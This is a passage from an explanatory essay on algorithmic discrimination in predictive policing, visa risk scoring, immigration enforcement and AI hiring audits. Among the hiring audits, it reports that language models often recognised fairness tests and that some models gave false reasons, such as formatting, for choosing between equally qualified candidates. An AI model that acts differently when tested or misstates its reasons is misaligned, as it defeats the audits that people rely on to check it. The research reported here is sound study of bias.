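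The crimes were simulated, and people in Bogotá report a smaller share of crimes than Americans do, so the size of the error may differ in other cities. It is also unclear which racial groups the error would harm. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults when both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. Uneven reporting could bring too many patrols to a minority neighbourhood or leave crime victims there with too little protection.

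### Tests on real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomised trial to examine whether forecasts change whom police arrest. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly assigned to show boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

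The racial mix of arrests was not significantly different on the two kinds of day. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66 per cent of arrests on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days. Total arrests in each division also stayed about the same. Inside the boxes, however, they rose sharply:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm days |
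|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime. The last two columns show that arrests per crime fell or barely changed, which supports this explanation.

The trial compared the algorithm with existing practice. As the paper acknowledges, it therefore can't show whether Los Angeles arrests were already biased, and it did not count stops and searches. It was also a poor test for a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so a distortion that built up in the records over months would have affected both. The algorithm also learned only from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so arrests did not enter its data.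 The paper says pessimism may be warranted if a force uses arrests or discretionary offences instead.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, offers more direct evidence about feedback loops. In November 2019, a large, unnamed American police force added two types of burglary to its PredPol settings. The change removed some boxes from officers' maps, but PredPol kept calculating them in the background, so Jabri could compare similar boxes with and without the extra patrols. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, but they also widened the racial gap in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell, while traffic arrests of Black people seem to have risen, though the evidence for that is weaker.

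Whether patrols raise or lower a box's future score therefore depends on the offence. Patrols reduce burglaries and robberies, which lowers the score and sends officers elsewhere. But patrols seem to increase the number of recorded traffic offences, so a forecast based on those would keep sending officers back to the same box. A police force can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully which crimes to include in the forecast.

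The Markup (2021), an American investigative news site, analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 police forces and left on an unsecured web server. It found that some forces had used the software for drug crime against the company's advice. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions, so the Oakland scenario was less hypothetical than PredPol's reply suggested.

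In 32 of the 38 places, Black or Latino people made up a larger share of residents in the most-targeted neighbourhoods than in the area as a whole. In 28 places, white people were over-represented in the least-targeted ones. The relationship was weak, with a median correlation of 0.16 between a neighbourhood's Black population and its number of predictions. The company's chief executive replied that people in the targeted areas were reporting more crime. He may have been right. The Markup had no independent measure of crime to compare with the predictions, so it could not determine whether the extra patrols would have been unjustified.

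A study led by one of PredPol's founders had already estimated that in Indianapolis the software would give Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company declined to adopt it, arguing that the change would take protection away from the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

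A loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2 per cent of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. The Markup later used the unvisited boxes to test accuracy, since an officer's presence in a visited box might have prevented the predicted crime. Sankin and Mattu, in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, examined 23,631 such predictions from 2018 and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. This is one city, and burglaries are rare in any one small box during a single shift, so the low hit rate doesn't prove that an analyst would have done better. But the predictions gave officers almost no reason to treat a person in one of these boxes as a suspect.

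### Who uses prediction now

Several American police forces have stopped using these systems. The R Street Institute reports that Chicago ended its list in 2019, and that Los Angeles dropped a person-based programme the same year and PredPol in 2020. That year, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. But SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over PredPol's customers and now sells forecasts as part of a larger package.

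In Britain, Kent Police took part in an early field trial of the same forecasting method, described in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Bedfordshire Police is using AI to try to stop crimes before they happen, according to *Fighting crime with code* (Hutchinson, 2026). The campaign group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that British police also predict who will offend and who will become a victim. It wants compulsory independent testing before any force uses such a system on the public.

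Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling. The ban would cover a list of people chosen for their personal characteristics, but generally not a map of high-risk streets.

The US Border Patrol has extended prediction to drivers far from any border. An Associated Press investigation, carried in PBS News' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that cameras record number plates across the country and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Latin Times explains that agents can then ask local police to stop the driver, often on a pretext such as speeding or tinted windows. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans'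 financial activity to choose whom to stop. The agency says the number-plate programme follows strict policies.

Smuggling rarely has a victim to report it, so if the results of these stops are used to update the algorithm, nearly all of its data will be incidents that officers discovered. The feedback loop in the urn model is strongest when there are no reported incidents to counteract it.

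## Visas and judging people by group averages

Crime forecasts affect a protected group through a proxy, such as an area on a map. A visa officer can read the applicant's nationality on the form, and the law often lets the officer act on it. If visitors from one country often overstay, officials may scrutinize the next applicant from there more closely, regardless of her own characteristics. This is statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to a group's average because that average is informative.

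The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s to explain why an employer who dislikes neither of two groups might still treat them differently. The employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, so he relies on his beliefs about the applicant's group. If those beliefs are false, it is easy to object to using them. It is harder to object in the case of visas, because the group averages may be true and using them may be lawful.

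### The UK streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. An early version used a series of yes/no questions, according to *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), an official watchdog. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, describes a later version that added up scores for nationality, age, occupation, travel history and other factors. That version also drew on the past year's records of immigration breaches by similar people.

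The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that applicants from those countries automatically got a red rating. This did not require machine learning; a minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), that neither the streaming tool nor its successor used AI.

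The colour determined how much attention an application got. In 2017 the visa centre in Croydon, south London, expected an officer to decide 75 green visit applications a day, or 35 amber, or 25 red. That is about six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Red and amber applications also got extra checks, such as a call to the applicant's employer. By 2019 an officer needed a manager's agreement to approve a red application, but generally not to refuse one.

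| Share of applications approved at Croydon | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit visas, January and February 2017 | 96.36% | 81.08% | 48.59% |
| African visitor visas, 2019 | 99.5% | – | 55% |

The UK Human Rights Blog contrasts 99.5 per cent for green with 48.59 per cent for red. Those figures come from different years, but the gap is about as wide within either year. The campaigners who later sued argued that the gap showed confirmation bias, meaning that officers gave more weight to evidence that fitted the colour. The gap could also mean that the tool was good at spotting weak applications. The Home Office could have separated the two explanations by hiding the colour from some officers and comparing their decisions.

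Other evidence is mixed. Officers approved about 3,100 red applications in those two months of 2017, so a red rating did not mean automatic refusal. Among applications to settle in Britain, they approved 72 per cent of those rated red and 62.5 per cent of those rated amber. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them. Bolt was satisfied that officers considered red applications individually, but was less sure about green ones.

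### Refusals that counted as evidence

A nationality could join the suspect list if the Home Office associated it with many "adverse events". These included overstaying and unauthorised work, but also visa refusals. A red rating made refusal more likely, and refusals helped keep the nationality on the list.

Suppose that countries A and B each send 1,000 applicants, and that 5 per cent of those who get a visa from either country will overstay. A is on the list, so all its applicants are rated red, and all of B's are rated green. If officers refuse each colour at Croydon's 2017 rates, they turn away 514 people from A and 36 from B. Of those they admit, 24 from A and 48 from B overstay. Counting both refusals and overstays as adverse events, A now has 538 and B has 84, although visa holders from both countries were equally likely to overstay and B had twice as many overstayers.

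The Home Office never disclosed its weights, so the real effect may have been smaller. But this feedback loop was easier to sustain than the one in policing, because a patrol has to find a crime before it adds to the record, whereas a visa officer's suspicion was enough to create an adverse event.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* sets out the grounds. The charity argued that the tool directly discriminated by race, which in British equality law includes nationality. It also argued that the loop made the tool irrational, and that the tool encouraged officials to rely on the rating when making decisions. A ministerial authorisation allowed the Home Office to examine some nationalities more rigorously,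 but the campaigners argued that it did not cover the decision itself.

On 3 August 2020, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but they denied that the tool discriminated. The Home Office told BBC News that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people". The campaigners got the suspension they wanted, but no court ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

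### What replaced it

For the next 14 months, officials sorted visit applications without using nationality, by asking four questions. Had the applicant recently travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived elsewhere in Europe? Would the trip cost no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income? Had the applicant or a sponsor worked for the past two years? Was the stay shorter than a month? Applications with at least three yes answers counted as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest went to a more senior one.

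The Home Office began using nationality to sort visa applications again in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation, and partly automated the sorting the following month. Inspectors read all 42 profiles then in use, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023* (2023). Forty-one of them combined nationality with other details to mark applications as complex. Nationality alone decided the sorting only for four low-risk nationalities, and in their favour.

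The inspectors judged that the new tool had routed 96 of 100 sampled applications correctly by its own criteria, and the chief inspector called the visa service "refreshingly well-run", according to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas*. However, the inspectors also found that one centre was referring all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and they could not establish a legal basis for this.

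### The argument for using nationality

The case for using nationality has three premises:

1. Overstay rates differ between nationalities.
2. Officers don't have time to examine every application closely.
3. Officials should use any relevant evidence to decide which applications to examine.

If all three hold, officials should look more closely at applicants from some countries.

The first premise is plausible, but the Home Office can't supply the figures. In *An inspection of overstayers*, Tuckett (2026) found that the Home Office has no reliable estimate of how many people overstay. It has published no data matching visas to departures since 2020, partly because its records miss some departures through Ireland. Its risk profiles therefore leave out overstaying and instead use asylum claims by people who had been given visas, and refusals for deception, such as forged documents.

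The asylum-claim label is less circular than the old count of refusals, because an officer's suspicion can't create an asylum claim. But claiming asylum is lawful, and some claimants are refugees. The deception label still depends on how thoroughly officers check. Staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that the new tool had sent for checking, but nobody counted the forgeries in applications that skipped the checks. The Home Office could compare nationalities fairly by giving the same checks to a random sample of applications from every country.

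Britain received more than 2.75 million visit visa applications in the year to June 2025, and each officer had to decide 22 to 35 complex cases a day. Some sorting is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to be by nationality.

Suppose 500 people apply for visas from each of two countries, A and B. If all of them got visas, 30 from A and 10 from B would overstay. Of the applicants who would leave on time, 60 per cent have visited before and gone home on time, compared with only 10 per cent of those who would overstay. The visa office can closely check 500 of the 1,000 applications.

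| Who gets a close check | Number checked | Future overstayers among them | Honest applicants from A | Honest applicants from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 500 | 20 | 235 | 245 |
| Everyone from A | 500 | 30 | 470 | 0 |
| Everyone without an earlier trip | 420 | 36 | 188 | 196 |

Checking by nationality works better than checking at random, as its defenders say. Checking by travel history works better still. It takes 80 fewer checks and burdens people from the two countries almost equally. If the office used the 80 spare checks on people from A who had travelled before, it would expect to reach less than one more overstayer.

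Nationality matters more when the office has time for fewer checks. With only 200, it would reach about 25 future overstayers if it picked first-time travellers from country A, and about 17 if it picked them from both countries. Individual evidence may also be missing. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Home Office got no reply to 36,263 requests to verify documents for visit visas. Travel history can also carry old discrimination forward, since an applicant whom officers once refused because of her nationality has had no chance to show that she would go home.

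The third premise leaves out the burden of being checked. In 2023, inspectors criticised a profile that covered everyone of one nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place. The Home Office justified it by saying that about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. About 94 of every 100 people the profile singled out had therefore made no claim. The profile did not require a specific check, but the Home Office replied that review by a more senior officer was itself additional scrutiny.

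Scrutiny delays visa applications even when they are approved, and a visa that arrives too late for a funeral or conference is no more useful to the applicant than a refusal. The Home Office decided 92 per cent of the non-complex applications it received on 1 November 2022 within 15 working days, but only 50 per cent of the complex ones. Both groups had paid the same fee.

Another objection is that people don't choose their nationality. That alone doesn't make a rule unfair, since nobody chooses their age either, and few people object to a minimum driving age. But everyone bears the burden of age rules at some point in life, while people whose nationality draws suspicion usually keep that nationality. Nationality is also a proxy for ethnicity. An older Home Office study of passengers arriving in Britain found that officers stopped some non-white groups more often, and that nationality and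 economic status explained only part of the difference.

Immigration law already sorts people by nationality. Americans can visit Britain without a visa and Nigerians can't, so a defender can argue that a closer look at some visa applicants may seem a minor addition. But anyone can read the list of countries whose citizens need visas and criticise ministers for it, while the Home Office keeps its risk profiles secret so that applicants can't get round them. Bolt, who led the inspection that Tuckett later published, accepts that concern but thinks it would help if the Home Office were somewhat more open about how it works.

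### The gatecrasher and individual evidence

Even if the figures are sound and nationality does add information, it might still be wrong to hold a group's record against a particular person. Philosophers of law discuss this problem using a case from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. They sue one spectator, knowing nothing else about him. The probability that he got in without paying is 50.1 per cent, and a civil claim need only be more likely true than not. Yet most people think the organisers should lose. If this evidence were enough, they could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

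Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) explains that the missing element is a causal connection between the evidence and what the man did. A witness who saw him climb the fence would report it because he climbed it. The count of seats has no such connection to his actions, so a court that relied on it could reach the right verdict only by luck.

On this view, a forged bank statement is evidence about the applicant who submitted it, because her own deception produced it. Her compatriots' overstay rate isn't evidence about her in the same way, because it would be the same however honest she was.

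Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), denies that the distinction is fundamental. We believe eyewitnesses because eyewitnesses are usually right, and that is also a generalisation. The Home Office's four questions fit his argument well. A steady job counts in an applicant's favour only because people with steady jobs usually go home, so an honest unemployed applicant is also put at a disadvantage by what other people did.

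In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher test the evidence differently, by asking whether it would have changed if the spectator had paid. The witness would probably not have testified against him, but the count of seats would hardly have changed. They add that if courts relied on the count, a spectator would gain almost nothing by paying. The suspect list had the same defect, since an applicant who had obeyed every condition of her previous visas would still have been rated red, whereas judging applicants by travel history at least rewards people who go home on time.

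The strongest reply to Thomson is that a visa rating can guide checks without deciding the application. Police may search a building because burglars often use it, as long as courts convict only on evidence about the accused. Similarly, an officer could use nationality to choose which bank statements to verify, then decide the application on the statements alone. This is roughly how the Home Office describes its present system.

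The reply works only if the rating doesn't influence the decision, and visas make that difficult. The rodeo's organisers had to prove their case against the spectator, but a visa applicant has to prove that she is a genuine visitor. Any doubt counts against her, and she can't disprove her group's average with documents. In 81 of the 100 cases sampled in 2023, inspectors found no sign that routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written in their notes that they took the routing into account, which staff said was standard wording.

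Thomson's argument therefore counts against refusing people because of their nationality or having a rule that makes approval harder for them. It is a much weaker objection to a quick check that an honest applicant will pass.

### Visa scoring in the Netherlands, Canada and the EU

In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, using variables that included nationality, sex and age. The ministry put applicants with high scores on an "intensive track", which could mean a longer investigation and a delay. The ministry's own data protection officer had warned that the system might discriminate.

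In 2018, Canada began using machine-learning models to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and it later extended the practice to other countries. The software can find a straightforward applicant eligible, and an officer then checks only for problems such as a criminal record. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, but applicants it doesn't find eligible may wait longer. The models also learned from past applications, so they may repeat earlier officers' preferences, as the admissions program at St George's did with earlier admissions decisions.

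A 2018 European Union regulation provides for screening visitors who don't need a visa by group averages. It created ETIAS, a travel authorisation system that the EU scheduled to start in late 2026. ETIAS software compares each application with risk indicators, which can combine nationality, age range, sex, place of residence, education and occupation. Officials may not base an indicator solely on sex or age, and may not use information that reveals race or religion. If an application matches an indicator, it goes to a national official, who must assess it individually and can't refuse it on the match alone.

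These indicators draw on overstaying statistics and on unusually high refusal rates within a group of travellers, among other sources. The EU could therefore recreate the loop that the British campaigners attacked, unless it separates refusals that officials confirmed on individual evidence from those that merely followed a warning. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* (2020) points out that the EU plans similar screening rules for people who do need visas.

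### Enforcement against people already in the country

A visa officer decides whether someone may enter the country, while an immigration enforcement officer may detain or remove someone who already has a home, a job or children there. Mistakes in enforcement do more harm, and the state usually has more information about the person, so it has less excuse for relying on group averages.

Britain's main system of this kind is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases for action such as removal or the withdrawal of services. Devine (2025), in *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*, reports that it covers about 41,000 people who face possible removal. Devine found little sign that the Home Office was using AI to decide visa applications. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still lists IPIC among the government's opaque tools.

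Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) describes the campaign group's August 2025 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator about IPIC. The group says IPIC applies predefined rules and that officials can filter cases by nationality. IPIC also uses data on people's links to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system, which could disadvantage groups the police watch more closely.

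The complaint also criticises the human review, alleging that caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and that they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group bases this on documents that it and several law firms obtained. If the allegations are accurate, IPIC makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it, much as the streaming tool did when only approval of a red application needed a manager's consent.

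Nationality can matter in enforcement because officials can't easily remove someone whose country refuses to issue a travel document. That is a fact about the person's own case, not a group average. Prioritising someone for enforcement because compatriots have often broken the rules would be statistical discrimination. The Home Office declined to give Privacy International details of how the tool works, on the grounds that migrants would game it, so outsiders can't tell in which of these ways it uses nationality.

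## Hiring and what audits of screening systems find

The Home Office recorded its use of nationality in profiles that inspectors could read. An employer who rejects people because of their race is unlikely to write that down, since it is illegal in most countries, and rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. Researchers therefore use paired audits, in which they submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compare the replies. If one group does better, qualifications can't be the reason, because they are the same for both groups.

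### Human employers and Amazon's model

The best-known test of this kind is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got callbacks about 9.7 per cent of the time, 50 per cent more often than those with distinctively Black names, which got them about 6.5 per cent of the time.

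Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the experiment at a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap in that experiment at 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names when comparing similar jobs at the same employer. These human results are the baseline for judging screening software, which usually replaces or advises people who were not neutral either.

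Amazon's attempt to automate résumé screening is a well-known early failure. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained a model on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Barocas and Selbst had already described a similar case as a hypothetical. Amazon's engineers made the model ignore those words, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't use other proxies for gender, and the company gave up the project.

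### Fourteen language models

Unlike Amazon's model, a general-purpose language model doesn't learn from one company's records, so its preferences must come from its training text or from the later training its developer uses to shape its answers.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 of these models as hiring managers. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers showed the model one candidate at a time, and it had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test, with twice as many pairs, compared men's and women's names.

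The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models had a significant gap in that direction.

| Model | Share of candidates accepted in race test | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points |
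|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | No clear gap | 0.53 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
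| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | No clear gap | 0.68 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 0.40 for Black names | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

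The smallest gaps in the table (the race gaps for Gemini and Grok, and the sex gap for Gemma) could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other gaps are too large to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then, in some models, settled near neutrality. OpenAI's three commercial models fit this account, since the first favored White names, the second favored Black names by a smaller margin, and the third showed no gap. But the experiment did not test the cause, and only one model represents the period before the overcorrection. A model's size or design may matter as well as its release date, because Meta's two Llama models came out within months of each other and only the smaller one had a clear race gap.

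Names can also affect individual decisions when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4 per cent). Of these, 871 favoured the White name and 904 the Black name, so they almost cancel out in the average. GPT-oss-120b was stricter and less consistent. It accepted only 13 per cent of candidates, and nearly half of those had an otherwise identical counterpart whom it rejected. Some of these differences may be due to particular names, and some to random variation between runs. Either way, a rejected applicant could fairly call the decision arbitrary, but not biased against her group.

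### How much a two-point gap matters

GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10 per cent of Black-named candidates and 8 per cent of White-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. The gap of 2.12 percentage points is small for a single application, but it is large relative to the rejection rates because the model accepted nearly everybody.

The number of people affected also depends on how many applications a system handles. If employers used this model to screen a million applicants with Black-coded names, about 21,200 fewer of them would get a phone interview than if the same people had White-coded names. Commercial systems work at this scale. Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, has reported 1.1 billion rejected applications, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). A model also has the same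 bias at every employer that uses it, so it can affect more applicants than one prejudiced manager in a single office.

The same arithmetic applies to a gap in the other direction. The later models' gap does not reliably make up for employers who still prefer White names, because the Black applicant who benefits may not be the one who lost a job elsewhere, and the White applicant who loses may never have gained from anyone's prejudice. Nobody chose the size of the correction either, which is three points in one Llama model and roughly zero in the other. An employer trying to repair past discrimination would at least have to decide how much to correct, in which jobs, and for what reason. Gao and colleagues conclude that a gap in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, and for an unplanned gap this seems right.

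### Audits that find other patterns

Other studies don't show such a clear reversal. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers, then rank the résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of tests and women's names in only 11 per cent. These models are now old, and they worked differently from a chatbot that answers yes or no.

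*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports that in a large 2025 experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, several language models gave higher scores to candidates with women's names but lower scores to those with Black men's names, at comparable qualifications. A single figure for race can miss the penalty for Black men. Suppose a model accepts Black women two percentage points more often than equally qualified White women, and Black men two percentage points less often than equally qualified White men. If each racial group has equal numbers of men and women, the overall race gap is zero. The race gaps in the table above combine men and women, so they can't rule out a penalty for Black men.

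An audit's result can also depend on the form of the test. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but placed some of them lower when ranking them side by side. To see whether this happened in other fields, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 different names on each of 12 invented profiles per field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

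They did not find the reversal. None of the 36 demographic differences they had planned to test was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the ratings, there may have been a slight advantage for Black-named candidates, about half the size of the one reported in the study of charitable aid.

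A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as race or sex. The first candidate gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger order effect in the opposite direction. When the four models they tested compared two résumés, all of them picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer who checks for this effect can deal with it by running every comparison in both orders.

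Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted one profile under four names associated with different races, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks are not evidence of a hidden preference. Identical profiles therefore can't show how a model ranks people. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to mix candidates of varying quality, and the models' responses then mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time.

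Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result themselves. In a check with reworded instructions, the ratings seemed to shift against Black-named candidates by 0.32 points. But the Black and White names had been on different applications, and when the researchers compared them on the same ones, the effect shrank to 0.01.

### Caste in India

Most of these audits use American racial categories. Roy and colleagues instead wrote résumés for 14 Indian jobs and varied whether the surnames were associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. One earlier Indian study had found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another had found no significant effect.

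Across the four models in the new study, caste surnames had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, which the study puts in the protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. For a legal job, Nemotron scored the protected-group name higher, giving Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. The researchers found these pairs by searching the results afterwards, so the pairs don't show that caste was the cause, but they do show that a model with no significant average bias can still treat two equally qualified people very differently.

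The study also tested first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. Three of the models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. The paper's opening summary, that there was little or no bias in any of the models, therefore understates the bias found in Nemotron.

When Roy and colleagues asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8 to 11 per cent of the surnames belonged to the protected castes and tribes, which make up about 29 per cent of India's population. The same models had shown no overall caste effect when they scored résumés against a job description. A model's associations with a group are therefore poor evidence of how it will treat an applicant from that group.

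### Do models pick the better candidate?

A system that selected applicants at random would have no average race gap, but it would be useless for hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether language models can identify the better of two candidates.

This is difficult to test with real applicants, since people disagree about who is better. The researchers avoided the problem by generating résumés from 186 real job advertisements. They started with a candidate who had exactly the required qualifications, then made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications or a weaker one by removing one to three required ones. The stronger candidate had every qualification the weaker one had and at least one more, so there was a right answer. The models could also decline to choose.

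Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96 per cent of pairs. Llama-3.3-70B did so in only 44 to 50 per cent of pairs that differed by one qualification. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter can settle by reading both résumés, but the small Llama-3.1-8B chose the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. The models' success rate was nine points lower on average with real résumés from an internet forum.

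The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates from different groups, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models picked someone in more than a tenth of these pairs. Sometimes they acknowledged that the candidates were equal, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the models chose White men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. Gao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, even though in this study the models compared two people and some résumés signalled race or sex through awards and memberships as well as names.

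A model can therefore be good at identifying qualifications and still choose between equally qualified applicants by race. This may affect many decisions for a popular job, where many applicants have nearly the same qualifications.

### What changing the name cannot detect

All of these experiments change a signal of group membership but keep the career history the same, so they miss the many proxies that are in the career history. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. If 100 men and 100 women apply, all of them able to do the job, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have such a gap, the employer interviews 90 men and 70 women. Changing James to Emma on any of these résumés doesn't change the model's decision, so an audit that only swaps names finds no bias.

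Deleting names from applications wouldn't help these women either. Anyone could still estimate an applicant's age from a graduation date, and the name of a college may reveal their race. A name is also an imprecise signal. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names suggest social class as well as race, and that a model might respond differently to dialect or a photograph than to a name.

These experiments also differ from real hiring because the researchers gave general-purpose models a short instruction, while a commercial product may add an employer's own data, a personality test or a cut-off score. To find out how such a product affects real applicants, an auditor needs records of who applied, who got through and how qualified they were. Usually only the employer and the vendor have those records.

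### People who follow biased recommendations

Employers often defend screening software by saying that it only advises and a person decides. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this defence in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled which racial group the system favoured and kept the candidates' qualifications comparable.

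People who had no AI advice, or advice that favoured no group, chose candidates of every race at about equal rates. People whose AI advice favoured one group also favoured that group, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

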